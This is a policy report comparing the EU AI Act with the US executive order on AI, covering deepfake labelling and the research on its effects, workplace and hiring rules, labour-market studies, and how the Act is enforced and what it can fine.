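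The First Amendment also restricts laws that force people to speak, including laws that require labels. Courts more readily uphold laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. A rule requiring image generators to embed an invisible mark would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than a rule requiring people to label political videos.

In 2024, California passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes. The creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, and in October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law. It allowed parody only with a label so large that it would have filled the video's whole screen. Mendez at first left in place a disclosure rule for audio, which would have suited the Biden robocall, but he struck down the law in August 2025.

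Article 50 has a lighter labeling rule for satire, which avoids labels that obscure the joke. An American court might still object because the government would be deciding which works are evidently satirical. European courts also protect free expression, but they more readily accept limits that are proportionate to a legitimate aim.

#### The Take It Down Act

Members of Congress agreed more on intimate images. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such images of a real person without consent, including AI-made ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find copies.

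This American law punishes people who publish the images and requires platforms to remove them. The EU's new bans restrict the systems that make the images, so they can stop the abuse before an image exists.

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that the 48-hour rule will lead platforms to remove lawful pictures, since they have little time to check a complaint and the law penalises them only for leaving images up. That risk is real, but a victim gains much more from quick removal, which neither Article 50 nor section 4.5 offered, than from a label.

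### How often AI content carries a mark

Before Article 50 applied, most companies did not meet its requirements. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image-generation systems and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and only 18% had adequate visible labelling of deepfakes. The large AI companies did better than the many small apps built on other firms' models. These figures are a baseline, since the companies were not yet legally required to comply.

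Platforms also often fail to label AI-generated content. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA metadata to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. Also in 2025, the publication *Indicator* posted about 500 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms and found labels on roughly 30% of them.

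Both tests used content from mainstream generators, whose makers had publicly promised to support labelling, and nobody had tried to hide where the content came from. The results would presumably be worse if a propagandist removed the marks first. Article 50 should raise the share of systems that mark their output, but it does not address what happens after content is uploaded.

### Do labels change what people believe?

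Labelling content as AI-generated can make people doubt it even when it is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 4,976 people in the United States and Britain true and false news headlines, some written by humans and others by AI. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants apparently assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely without human supervision.

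Labelling an argument as AI-written may not make it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points. The labels did not significantly change this effect, even though more than nine in ten participants believed them. This is reasonable, since an argument can be good or bad whoever wrote it.

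Warnings also do not fully counter fabricated evidence, which is more troubling. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with a total of about 670 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or misconduct, and some received a specific warning that the video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence but did not remove it. Many participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it when they judged the person's guilt.

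These were survey experiments, in which people see one message and answer questions straight away. Phone users scroll past labels quickly, so the real effects are probably smaller. None of the three experiments measured the effects of years of labelling, which might lead people to treat unlabelled content as genuine.

### AI in the 2024 elections

Researchers who counted AI fakes in the 2024 elections found few, though many experts had expected large numbers. The Alan Turing Institute in London identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

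Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world, collected by the magazine *Wired*. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive. A candidate might use AI to translate a speech, for example. They concluded that the makers of the deceptive half could have produced similar content cheaply without AI, by editing a video or hiring an actor.

Such counts miss private messages and fakes that nobody recognised, so the true number was higher. Meta also had reason to report a low figure. Still, AI was a small part of election disinformation in 2024 according to three counts that used different methods. People who want to believe something false about an opponent rarely need a convincing video. But generators have improved a great deal since then, so the counts are weak evidence about the 2026 elections.

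### Chatbots that persuade

More recent research suggests that conversation with AI may matter more than fake pictures. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The most effective strategy was to fill the conversation with factual claims. Additional training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. These changes also made the models' claims less accurate.

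Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of real candidates. Two months before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters almost 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical campaign advertisements in earlier elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

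Participants in the candidate experiments knew they were talking to an AI, so they had in effect received the notice that Article 50(1) requires, and the chatbot still persuaded them. The experiments do not show that chatbots are swinging elections, because the researchers paid people to have the conversations. A campaign would first have to get undecided voters to talk to its chatbot, which is much harder than showing them an advertisement.

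The AI Act has a stronger rule for systems intended to influence an election or people's votes. It classes them as high-risk, so a party's persuasion chatbot will have to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027. A general chatbot that gives a slanted answer about a candidate is not covered, because it is not intended to influence votes. The executive order had no rule on political persuasion by AI.

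### Does labelling address the harm?

The main objection to labelling is that people learn from a label where content came from, but not whether it is true. A health ministry's accurate video with an AI presenter needs a label, while a real photograph of an old riot with a false caption does not. Altay and Gilardi's experiment suggests that labels can do harm, because they make people doubt accurate content like the ministry's video too.

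People determined to deceive can also avoid the rules. A foreign intelligence service will not add an EU icon to its deepfakes, and it can use an open-weight model with no watermark. If only honest publishers label their work, the label mostly identifies people who meant no harm, and the lack of a label may make a fake look more credible.

Supporters of labelling can reasonably reply that it works against impersonation. The robocall deceived voters about who was speaking. Once voters know that a machine produced the voice, they know that Biden did not say those words, and the message loses most of its authority. The same is true of a relative's cloned voice asking for money, or a fake video of a chief executive.

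Supporters can also point out that few liars are as determined as an intelligence service. The magician who made Kramer's recording used a commercial website and finished in a morning. If such websites mark everything they generate by default, people who take the easiest route will leave traces, even if experts do not. A rule that stops only careless offenders can still be worthwhile, as long as nobody treats unmarked content as proven genuine.

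Marking content helps only if the audience sees the information. Social media platforms could display it, but in 2025 they mostly did not, and a phone call cannot. Requiring large platforms to read and show the marks would probably achieve more than adding duties for AI providers. The Digital Services Act gives the European Commission a way to press for this, but section 4.5 of the US executive order gave US officials none.

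For other harms, prohibiting the act itself works better than labeling. The FCC could fine Kramer without deciding what counts as a deepfake, and a victim of fake nudes needs the picture removed. False claims and slanted arguments are harder to regulate, because a general ban would make the government the judge of political truth. Labels appeal to lawmakers partly because they avoid that role, but for the same reason they do little against a lie that people will believe even when they know a machine produced it.

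## How did each address jobs and working conditions?

Employers can use AI to manage workers, for example to rank job applicants or track how fast warehouse staff pack boxes. They can also use it to do work they would otherwise pay people to do. The AI Act has detailed rules on managing workers with AI but none on job losses. Biden's executive order dealt with both, but mostly by asking officials to write guidance and reports.

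### Which workplace tools are high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes employment. Point 4 covers recruitment tools, including software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. It also covers tools that help decide working conditions, promotions or dismissals, and tools that monitor and evaluate how people work.

The EU AI Act treats software that allocates tasks as high-risk only if it does so on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits. A delivery app that gives the best shifts to couriers who rarely refuse an order is therefore high-risk, but one that sends each order to the nearest courier may not be. The wording is broad enough to protect freelancers as well as employees.

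Under the EU AI Act, a program that ranks job applicants is always high-risk because ranking them is profiling, while a program that only converts CVs into a standard format is not high-risk.

The July 2026 amendment left this list of employment uses unchanged, but the duties for them now start on 2 December 2027.

### What providers and employers must do

A company that sells a hiring tool must check its training data for bias and ensure that the data represent the people it will be used to assess, just as the provider of a credit-scoring system must. If an employer's past hires were mostly men in their thirties, a model trained on its records may favor similar applicants.

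To find such bias, a developer often needs data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which data protection law normally makes hard to use. The Act allows developers to use this data when strictly necessary, if synthetic or anonymised data would not work and they delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias. The July 2026 amendment extended this permission to employers that use high-risk tools, according to Osborne Clarke. The permission already applies, so companies can start testing before December 2027.

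An employer is usually a deployer, so it must follow the provider's instructions and put a competent person with real authority in charge of oversight. If it suspects the tool is endangering people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and alert the provider and the regulator. The Act does not specify how long a recruiter must spend on each decision, so an employer could technically meet the oversight duty even if its recruiter approves hundreds of rankings an hour.

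Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Employers do not have to consult anyone or obtain consent. They must also tell outside job applicants that they are using such a system, just as a bank must tell loan applicants.

Most private employers do not have to assess how a hiring tool affects fundamental rights. That duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services, as well as the lenders and insurers mentioned earlier. A supermarket can therefore rank cashiers without the assessment that a city hospital ranking nurses must do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft form for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

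### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an employer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them, if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a rejected applicant could learn that the tool had ranked her 212th because she lacked a certificate, and that the recruiter had read only the top 100 applications.

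It is unclear whether she can use this right yet. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the July amendment did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An employer could reasonably argue that the right covers no systems until then.

She may have a similar right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask for a clear explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. The GDPR right covers decisions that software makes alone, or that people make by relying heavily on its score. Article 86 will matter most when a recruiter uses the ranking but also exercises some judgment, which is probably more common.

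### The ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a call centre may not use software that analyses its agents' voices for signs of anger. The Commission's guidelines also apply the ban to recruitment, so an employer may not use AI to score applicants' enthusiasm from their faces in a video interview.

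The guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heartbeats. Under this reading, an employer may use a language model to look for signs of frustration in employees' emails, though a worker might find that just as intrusive. Such a tool could still be high-risk if the employer uses it to evaluate staff. Tiredness doesn't count as an emotion, so a haulage company may use a camera that warns drowsy drivers.

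Another prohibition in the same article stops employers from using biometric data to work out whether someone belongs to a trade union.

### Stronger national rules

The Act sets a minimum for workers' rights. Under Article 2(11), member states may keep or pass laws that better protect workers when employers use AI, and unions may negotiate better terms. Several countries already go further than the Act requires. This freedom is unusual in a law meant to prevent 27 different sets of AI rules.

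In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, the elected body that represents staff, before introducing technology that can monitor them. Since 2021, Spain has required companies to tell workers' representatives how algorithms that affect working conditions operate. In France, employers must consult the works council about new technology. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools because it had begun using them before the consultation ended.

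These national rights already apply, and they are stronger than Article 26(7) because a works council that can delay or block a tool has leverage in negotiations.

The EU has gone further for people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Under its Platform Work Directive of 2024, a platform may not let software alone suspend or close a worker's account, and it must review important automated decisions if the worker asks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar rules for all workplaces.

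### What the order asked of employers

Biden's executive order set ambitious principles for the workplace but gave officials much weaker instructions. According to the text in the Federal Register, all workers needed "a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining", and employers should not use AI in ways that "encourage undue worker surveillance".

Section 6(b) of the US executive order gave the Secretary of Labor 180 days to publish principles and best practices for employers. These had to cover job losses, pay, health and safety, and the data employers collect about their staff. Other agencies then had to consider encouraging employers to adopt them, but the order did not require employers to do so.

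The Department of Labor published eight principles in May 2024 and a guide to good practice that October. It advised employers to involve workers in choosing AI tools, to be open about what the tools record, and to retrain people whose work AI takes over. The Economic Policy Institute's *Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence* describes the documents as a roadmap for responsible use. That is fair, but employers did not have to follow them, so workers lost no enforceable rights when Trump rescinded the order.

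#### Pay for monitored workers

The order also required guidance on pay for people whose work AI monitors or assists. Suppose software that counts keystrokes records only seven of an insurance clerk's eight hours because she spent one hour reading paper files. If she earns $20 an hour and her employer pays her by the software's count, she loses $20 and the employer has broken the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which requires pay for all hours worked.

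In the bulletin *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* (2024), Jessica Looman, head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, explained to field staff how laws her division enforces apply to AI. She warned employers against relying heavily on AI systems, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *Federal Wage Hour Watchdog Weighs in on Employers’ AI Use*. An employer could be liable even if another company had designed the software, according to ArentFox Schiff's *DOL Issues Guidance on Workplace AI*.

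The bulletin also warned that a 1988 law, which stops most private employers from using lie detectors, can apply to AI meant to detect lies from a person's eyes, voice or expressions. The law is the closest American counterpart to the EU's ban on inferring emotions, but it covers only lie detection.

The department has since withdrawn the bulletin because Biden's order ended, according to its list of *Field Assistance Bulletins*. The statutes are still in force, so the clerk can still claim her $20, but she no longer has a clear official document to show her employer.

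#### Hiring by federal contractors

Section 7.3(a) gave the Secretary of Labor a year to publish guidance on AI and discrimination in hiring by federal contractors. The department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) published it about six months early, in April 2024. OFCCP explained in *The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs Releases New Guidance* that contractors' existing duties on equal opportunity also covered decisions made with AI.

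This guidance had more force than the general principles because it rested on an enforceable duty. An executive order from 1965 banned contractors from discriminating by race, sex and other characteristics, and required larger ones to take active steps towards equal opportunity. The office could inspect a contractor's hiring records, and a company that broke the rules could lose its government business.

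Trump revoked the 1965 order on 21 January 2025, the day after he rescinded Biden's order on AI (OFCCP, 2026). The department then told the office to stop all investigations and enforcement under the 1965 order, according to SHRM's *OFCCP Stops All Enforcement Activity Under Rescinded EO*. Hoff (2025) reported in *Gutted By Trump Executive Order, OFCCP Scrubs Its Website* that the office had removed years of guidance from its website by early February. The order's regulations ended on 26 October 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework*. Contractors still have separate, narrower duties towards veterans and people with disabilities.

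Losing the hiring guidance matters more than losing the wage bulletin, because much of the guidance explained duties that one president had created and another could remove. Only Congress can repeal the statutes that the wage bulletin explained.

### One hiring tool in Paris and Chicago

Suppose a company that sells to the US government and has offices in Paris and Chicago buys a language-model tool to rank job applicants. Each office has 400 applicants for an accounting job, half of them women. The recruiters read only the top 100 applications.

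Bias is a realistic danger when AI screens job applicants. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), at the University of Washington, had three language models match more than 500 real CVs to job descriptions, changing only the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in only 11%.

If the tool puts 60 men and 40 women in the top 100 in each city, it has selected 30% of the men and 20% of the women, so the women's rate is 67% of the men's. American guidelines from 1978 treat a figure below 80% as a sign of discrimination that the employer may have to justify. The AI Act has no such threshold, and EU and national discrimination law determine whether the result is illegal.

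| | Paris office | Chicago office |
|---|---|---|
| During 2024 | No duties from the Act; GDPR, French labour law and discrimination law | Guidance under Biden's order, backed by older duties for contractors; federal discrimination law |
| December 2026 | Ban on inferring emotions and support for AI literacy, plus the laws above | Nothing from Biden's order; federal discrimination law and an Illinois law on AI in hiring |
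| From 2 December 2027 | The high-risk duties as well | No change under current law |

In Paris, the French labour code already requires the company to tell applicants about its recruitment methods and to inform the works council before using them. From December 2027, the Act will also require human oversight, logs and an explanation for rejected applicants. The exception for older lending systems also covers older hiring tools, so the company may avoid these duties if it buys the tool before then.

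A company could save money by asking a general chatbot to rank CVs, but this would be risky after December 2027. Under Article 25, a business that gives a general AI system a high-risk purpose can become its provider. The company would then have all of a provider's duties, even though it has never seen the underlying model's training data. Many employers are probably unaware of this rule, which may affect their use of generative AI more than any other part of the Act.

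A woman in Chicago who is rejected by a hiring tool can sue under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers hiring methods that disadvantage women without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give cases about unintended discrimination low priority, so she may have to sue without their help. She may also sue the company that made the tool. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let older applicants bring a joint claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers.

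Illinois has replaced part of what the federal government removed. Since 1 January 2026, its employers have had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, and they may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect. The applicant in Chicago has a right to notice under an AI law almost two years before the Act gives one to the applicant in Paris. An applicant in a state without such a law has only the older federal protections.

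### Why the AI Act does not cover job loss

The EU AI Act is modelled on product safety law, which deals with defective or dangerous products, so it does little to protect workers who lose their jobs because an AI system works well. For example, if an accounting department replaced ten accountants with an accurate, secure and unbiased system, the system could meet every requirement in the Act.

The Act's legal basis also limits what it can do for workers. The Act depends mainly on the treaty article on the single market, which excludes measures on the "rights and interests of employed persons". The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), depends on that article alone. A duty to tell workers about a product is already close to the limit of what the article allows, and a right to compensation for workers whom AI replaces would go well beyond it.

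Member states also control most employment policy. The EU can coordinate and fund it but may not harmonise national employment laws. Another treaty article lets the EU set minimum standards for dismissals if every member government agrees. Lawmakers could therefore have proposed a separate law on job losses from AI, but it would have been much harder to pass.

The EU has older measures that apply whatever the cause of job losses. A 1998 directive requires employers to consult workers' representatives before large-scale redundancies. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund pays for retraining and job-search help, usually after at least 200 people have lost their jobs in a restructuring. Its rules have explicitly included automation since 2021. The much larger European Social Fund Plus, worth about €99 billion for 2021 to 2027, supports training and employment more generally. National governments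 pay unemployment benefits.

### The two reports Biden commissioned

Biden could not create a new benefit without Congress, but he could ask for information. Section 6(a) of his executive order gave officials 180 days to write two reports. The Council of Economic Advisers, a small group of White House economists, had to examine AI's effects on the labour market. The Secretary of Labor had to assess how well the government could support workers who lost their jobs to AI.

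#### The economists' report

The Council published its first results in March 2024 and a fuller analysis, *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that July. Its method starts from a government database that describes what people do in each occupation. The database rates the importance of 41 activities, and the economists judged that AI could affect 16 of them. They put all the ratings on a common scale and calculated:

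Exposure = average importance of the 16 activities − average importance of the other 25

A score of zero means that both groups of activities matter equally to the job. Architects and engineers scored highest, at 0.44. The economists called the top quarter of occupations highly exposed, and these accounted for 20% of employment.

Exposure alone does not show whether AI will help workers or replace them. The economists therefore measured how difficult the 16 activities were in each occupation, assuming that complex work would be harder for AI to take over. About 10% of American workers were in jobs that were both highly exposed and relatively undemanding, according to Axios' *10% of workers are vulnerable to AI, advisers tell Biden* (2024). The Council called these workers potentially vulnerable. They included many office clerks and transport workers. By contrast, only 4% of architects and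 engineers were in the vulnerable group, although 90% were highly exposed.

Exposure to AI was most common among workers on lower-middle incomes. More than a third of workers in the third and fourth tenths of the earnings scale had highly exposed jobs. If AI replaced these people while helping engineers and other well-paid workers, inequality would rise.

The ranking of occupations is more useful than the headline totals. The 20% mostly reflects the economists' choice to count the top quarter of occupations, and they acknowledge that a different cut-off would give a different share. They did not try to predict total employment or when any effects would arrive.

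They found little sign that AI was already changing employment. In 2023, industries with many exposed workers did not grow much more slowly than their long-run trends. Jobs in the vulnerable group had grown more slowly than other jobs for nearly two decades, so generative AI could not have been the original cause.

#### The report on displaced workers

The order required the Secretary of Labor to send the president a report examining unemployment insurance and federal training programmes and suggesting ways to strengthen them, including new laws. It did not require the Secretary to send the report to Congress, which would have had to pass those laws, or to make it public. On 29 April 2024 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) declared every 180-day task complete, which would include this report.

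The Trump administration remained interested in retraining, and it differed less from the Biden administration on displaced workers than on workers' rights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the "rapid retraining" of workers displaced by AI, using the Labor Department's discretionary funds, as HR Dive reported. The plan also proposed a research centre to study AI's effects on work. In August the Department of Labor encouraged states to spend existing training money on AI skills, including for people who had lost their jobs.

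### What has happened to employment

#### Young workers in the United States

The most worrying evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) ranked occupations by exposure to AI and compared employment by age group before and after generative AI became widespread. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to mid-2025.

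Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of young software developers was almost 20% below its late-2022 peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and there were none where people mostly use it as an aid.

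Another possible explanation for the decline is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The economists partly address this by comparing junior staff in exposed jobs with their colleagues at the same firm, since a firm's general troubles should affect both groups. The result also holds when they exclude technology companies. But interest rates and other changes could still affect junior staff in exposed jobs more than their colleagues. The decline also began soon after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had reorganised their work around AI.

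#### Workers in Denmark

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with non-users.

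Chatbot users in Denmark reported saving about 3% of their working time, but chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations studied, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 1%. This is strong evidence against large early effects on people with jobs, because Danish registers cover the whole population and the estimates are precise.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Danish study mostly shows what happened to existing workers, while the American one shows a fall in employment among people firms would normally be hiring. A company can stop hiring juniors without cutting its current workers' pay. The studies also cover different countries, periods and age groups, so neither result disproves the other.

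#### Studies from 2026

Edlich and Slok (2026) point out in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that most research measures what AI could theoretically do in each occupation. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, instead gave more weight to the tasks people actually use the company's models for. They compared exposed and unexposed workers in the US government's monthly household survey and found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers since late 2022. However, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14%, a barely statistically significant result. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in reassuring findings, but the result for young workers is not reassuring and agrees with the payroll study.

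Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, studied more than 12,000 firms in Europe and also found no sign that adopting AI led to job cuts in the short run. They estimated that it raised output per worker by about 4%. The firms may have used this gain to sell more instead of employing fewer people. But their competitors could lose business and staff as a result, and a comparison of firms can miss this.

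Based on these studies, AI probably did not cause mass unemployment up to about 2025, but entry-level hiring fairly likely declined in some occupations. The studies are much weaker evidence about late 2026, because their data mostly cover people using chatbots for parts of their jobs, whereas today's AI agents can complete long tasks with little help.

### What the evidence means for each approach

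If the main effect so far is that firms hire fewer beginners, most existing protections in Europe will not help the people affected. Redundancy rules apply when an employer dismisses people, and the adjustment fund is for people who have lost jobs, so neither covers a graduate whom nobody has hired. The AI Act would give her a fair ranking and an explanation if she applied for a job, but it does not affect how many posts a company advertises. National governments could help her more, for example by subsidising apprenticeships or first jobs.

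The American programmes that Biden asked the Secretary of Labor to review have a similar gap, since unemployment insurance generally requires a record of recent work. The economists' report also missed people early in their careers, because it gave everyone in an occupation the same score, so a junior programmer looked as safe as a senior one. It predicted that clerks would be the most vulnerable and that complex work would be safer, but young software developers were among the first to show a clear decline in employment.

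The economists wrote the report when there was hardly any data, so this is a reason to repeat the exercise often rather than to dismiss their work. New studies should use payroll records that show workers' ages and when firms hire. A president can order such studies without a new law, but Congress would still have to fund any help that the results might justify.

The Act's employment rules address a different problem, for which the evidence does not depend on forecasts. Employers already use AI to rank applicants, and researchers have shown that language models can rank them unfairly. This makes the case for delaying protection until December 2027 weaker for hiring tools than for most other high-risk systems.

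## How is the EU AI Act enforced?

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on AI systems. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models and, since the July 2026 amendment, has also supervised many of the best-known chatbots. It has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had questioned dozens of companies but had not announced any fines.

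### Who supervises what

Each member state must appoint a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that already checks whether toys and machines on sale are safe. The authority can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and its other checks were not enough.

If the authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does too little, the authority can keep the system off its national market, and it must tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months (30 days for prohibited practices), the measure counts as justified and the other member states must act too.

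Under the 2024 text, the AI Office could monitor an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The amended Article 75, in the version from Osborne Clarke, makes the AI Office the only supervisor of such systems and of AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search among these services.

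National authorities supervise some AI systems even when the same company developed both the system and the model it uses. These are AI in products that EU safety law covers, AI for critical infrastructure or the courts, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The AI Office's exclusive power also covers only providers, and extends to deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider.

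| Case | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| US company selling a chatbot built on its own model | AI Office |
| German bank using that chatbot | German authority |
| Recruitment tool built on another company's model | National authority for the tool, AI Office for the model |
| Grok, xAI's chatbot on the platform X | AI Office |
| AI system used by an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

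A national authority investigating a biased recruitment tool may need to know how the underlying model works. If it cannot get this information from the companies, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply any relevant information within 30 days. An authority that suspects the US company's chatbot breaks the rules can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. This arrangement spares companies 27 separate investigations of the same chatbot, but an authority that spots a problem early may have to wait.

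### From a question to a fine

If the AI Office suspects, for example, that a company has released a model that gives beginners useful help in making a dangerous virus, it can begin with an informal "structured dialogue" or use its formal powers immediately.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents the Act requires the company to keep, and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, a deadline and the possible fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. Here the AI Office would probably ask for the company's own tests on biological weapons.

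Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the company's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of national representatives. The Office can hire independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The experts could then test how the model answers dangerous questions.

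Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company meet its documentation and copyright duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request. If the company offers commitments during its dialogue with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

The Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not set this condition for ordering a model's withdrawal, even though that is a much harsher step. The Commission would still have to show that withdrawal was necessary and appropriate, and it would struggle to do so in court without having tested the model.

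Article 101 allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can fine a company just for refusing to answer or for denying access to its model, although Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that the Commission can first send a second request.

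For the AI systems it supervises under Article 75, the AI Office can also inspect a company's premises, with a national judge's approval where national law requires it, and order the company to keep its records. It can charge a company that breaks the rules for the cost of the investigation. The detailed procedure was still a draft in October 2026. The AI Office has five years to impose a penalty, and under the draft each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

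### How large the fines can be

The maximum fine is a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the share is always higher:

| Breach | Maximum fine | With €50 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 99) | €35 million or 7% | €3.5 billion |
| Duties for high-risk systems and transparency (Article 99) | €15 million or 3% | €1.5 billion |
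| Wrong or misleading information about an AI system (Article 99) | €7.5 million or 1% | €500 million |
| Any breach by the provider of a general-purpose model (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% | €1.5 billion |

The fine for a false answer about a model can be three times the fine for a false answer about the chatbot built on it. The AI Office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it delays cooperating with an investigation of an AI system. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion a year, or about €137 million a day, the charge could reach €6.8 million a day.

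Article 99 caps fines for small companies at a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000 for failing to label deepfakes, because 3% of its turnover is less than the fixed amount of €15 million. The July 2026 amendment extended most of this relief to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, has no such rule, so the same start-up could in theory be fined €15 million. The Commission would have trouble defending that sum, because fines must be proportionate.

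Most fines would be well below these limits. Regulators must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and, under Article 99, whether the company reported it. The Commission must also consider any commitments a model provider made in a code of practice, which gives companies another reason to sign one. Each member state writes more detailed penalty rules for its own authorities and decides how far they can fine public bodies.

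### How outsiders can report a breach

Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, even if the breach did not harm them. They can use an online form to complain about systems that the AI Office supervises.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the European Commission about the model's provider. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55, from missing documentation to poor cybersecurity. The company must give its name, and the provider may later see the file. As PPC Land points out, complaining about a supplier is a commercial decision as well as a legal one. A recruitment firm that depends on one model will probably complain only if it is ready to switch to another.

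Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members of AI providers can report the providers anonymously through a whistleblower tool that the Commission opened in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing who they are. EU whistleblowing law also protects them from retaliation.

These channels leave out many people whom the models affect. A novelist who thinks a developer ignored her opt-out from data mining cannot use the online form, because it excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. She cannot use the channel for companies either, unless she builds AI products. She could sue for copyright infringement or write to the AI Office informally, but she has no formal complaint procedure at EU level.

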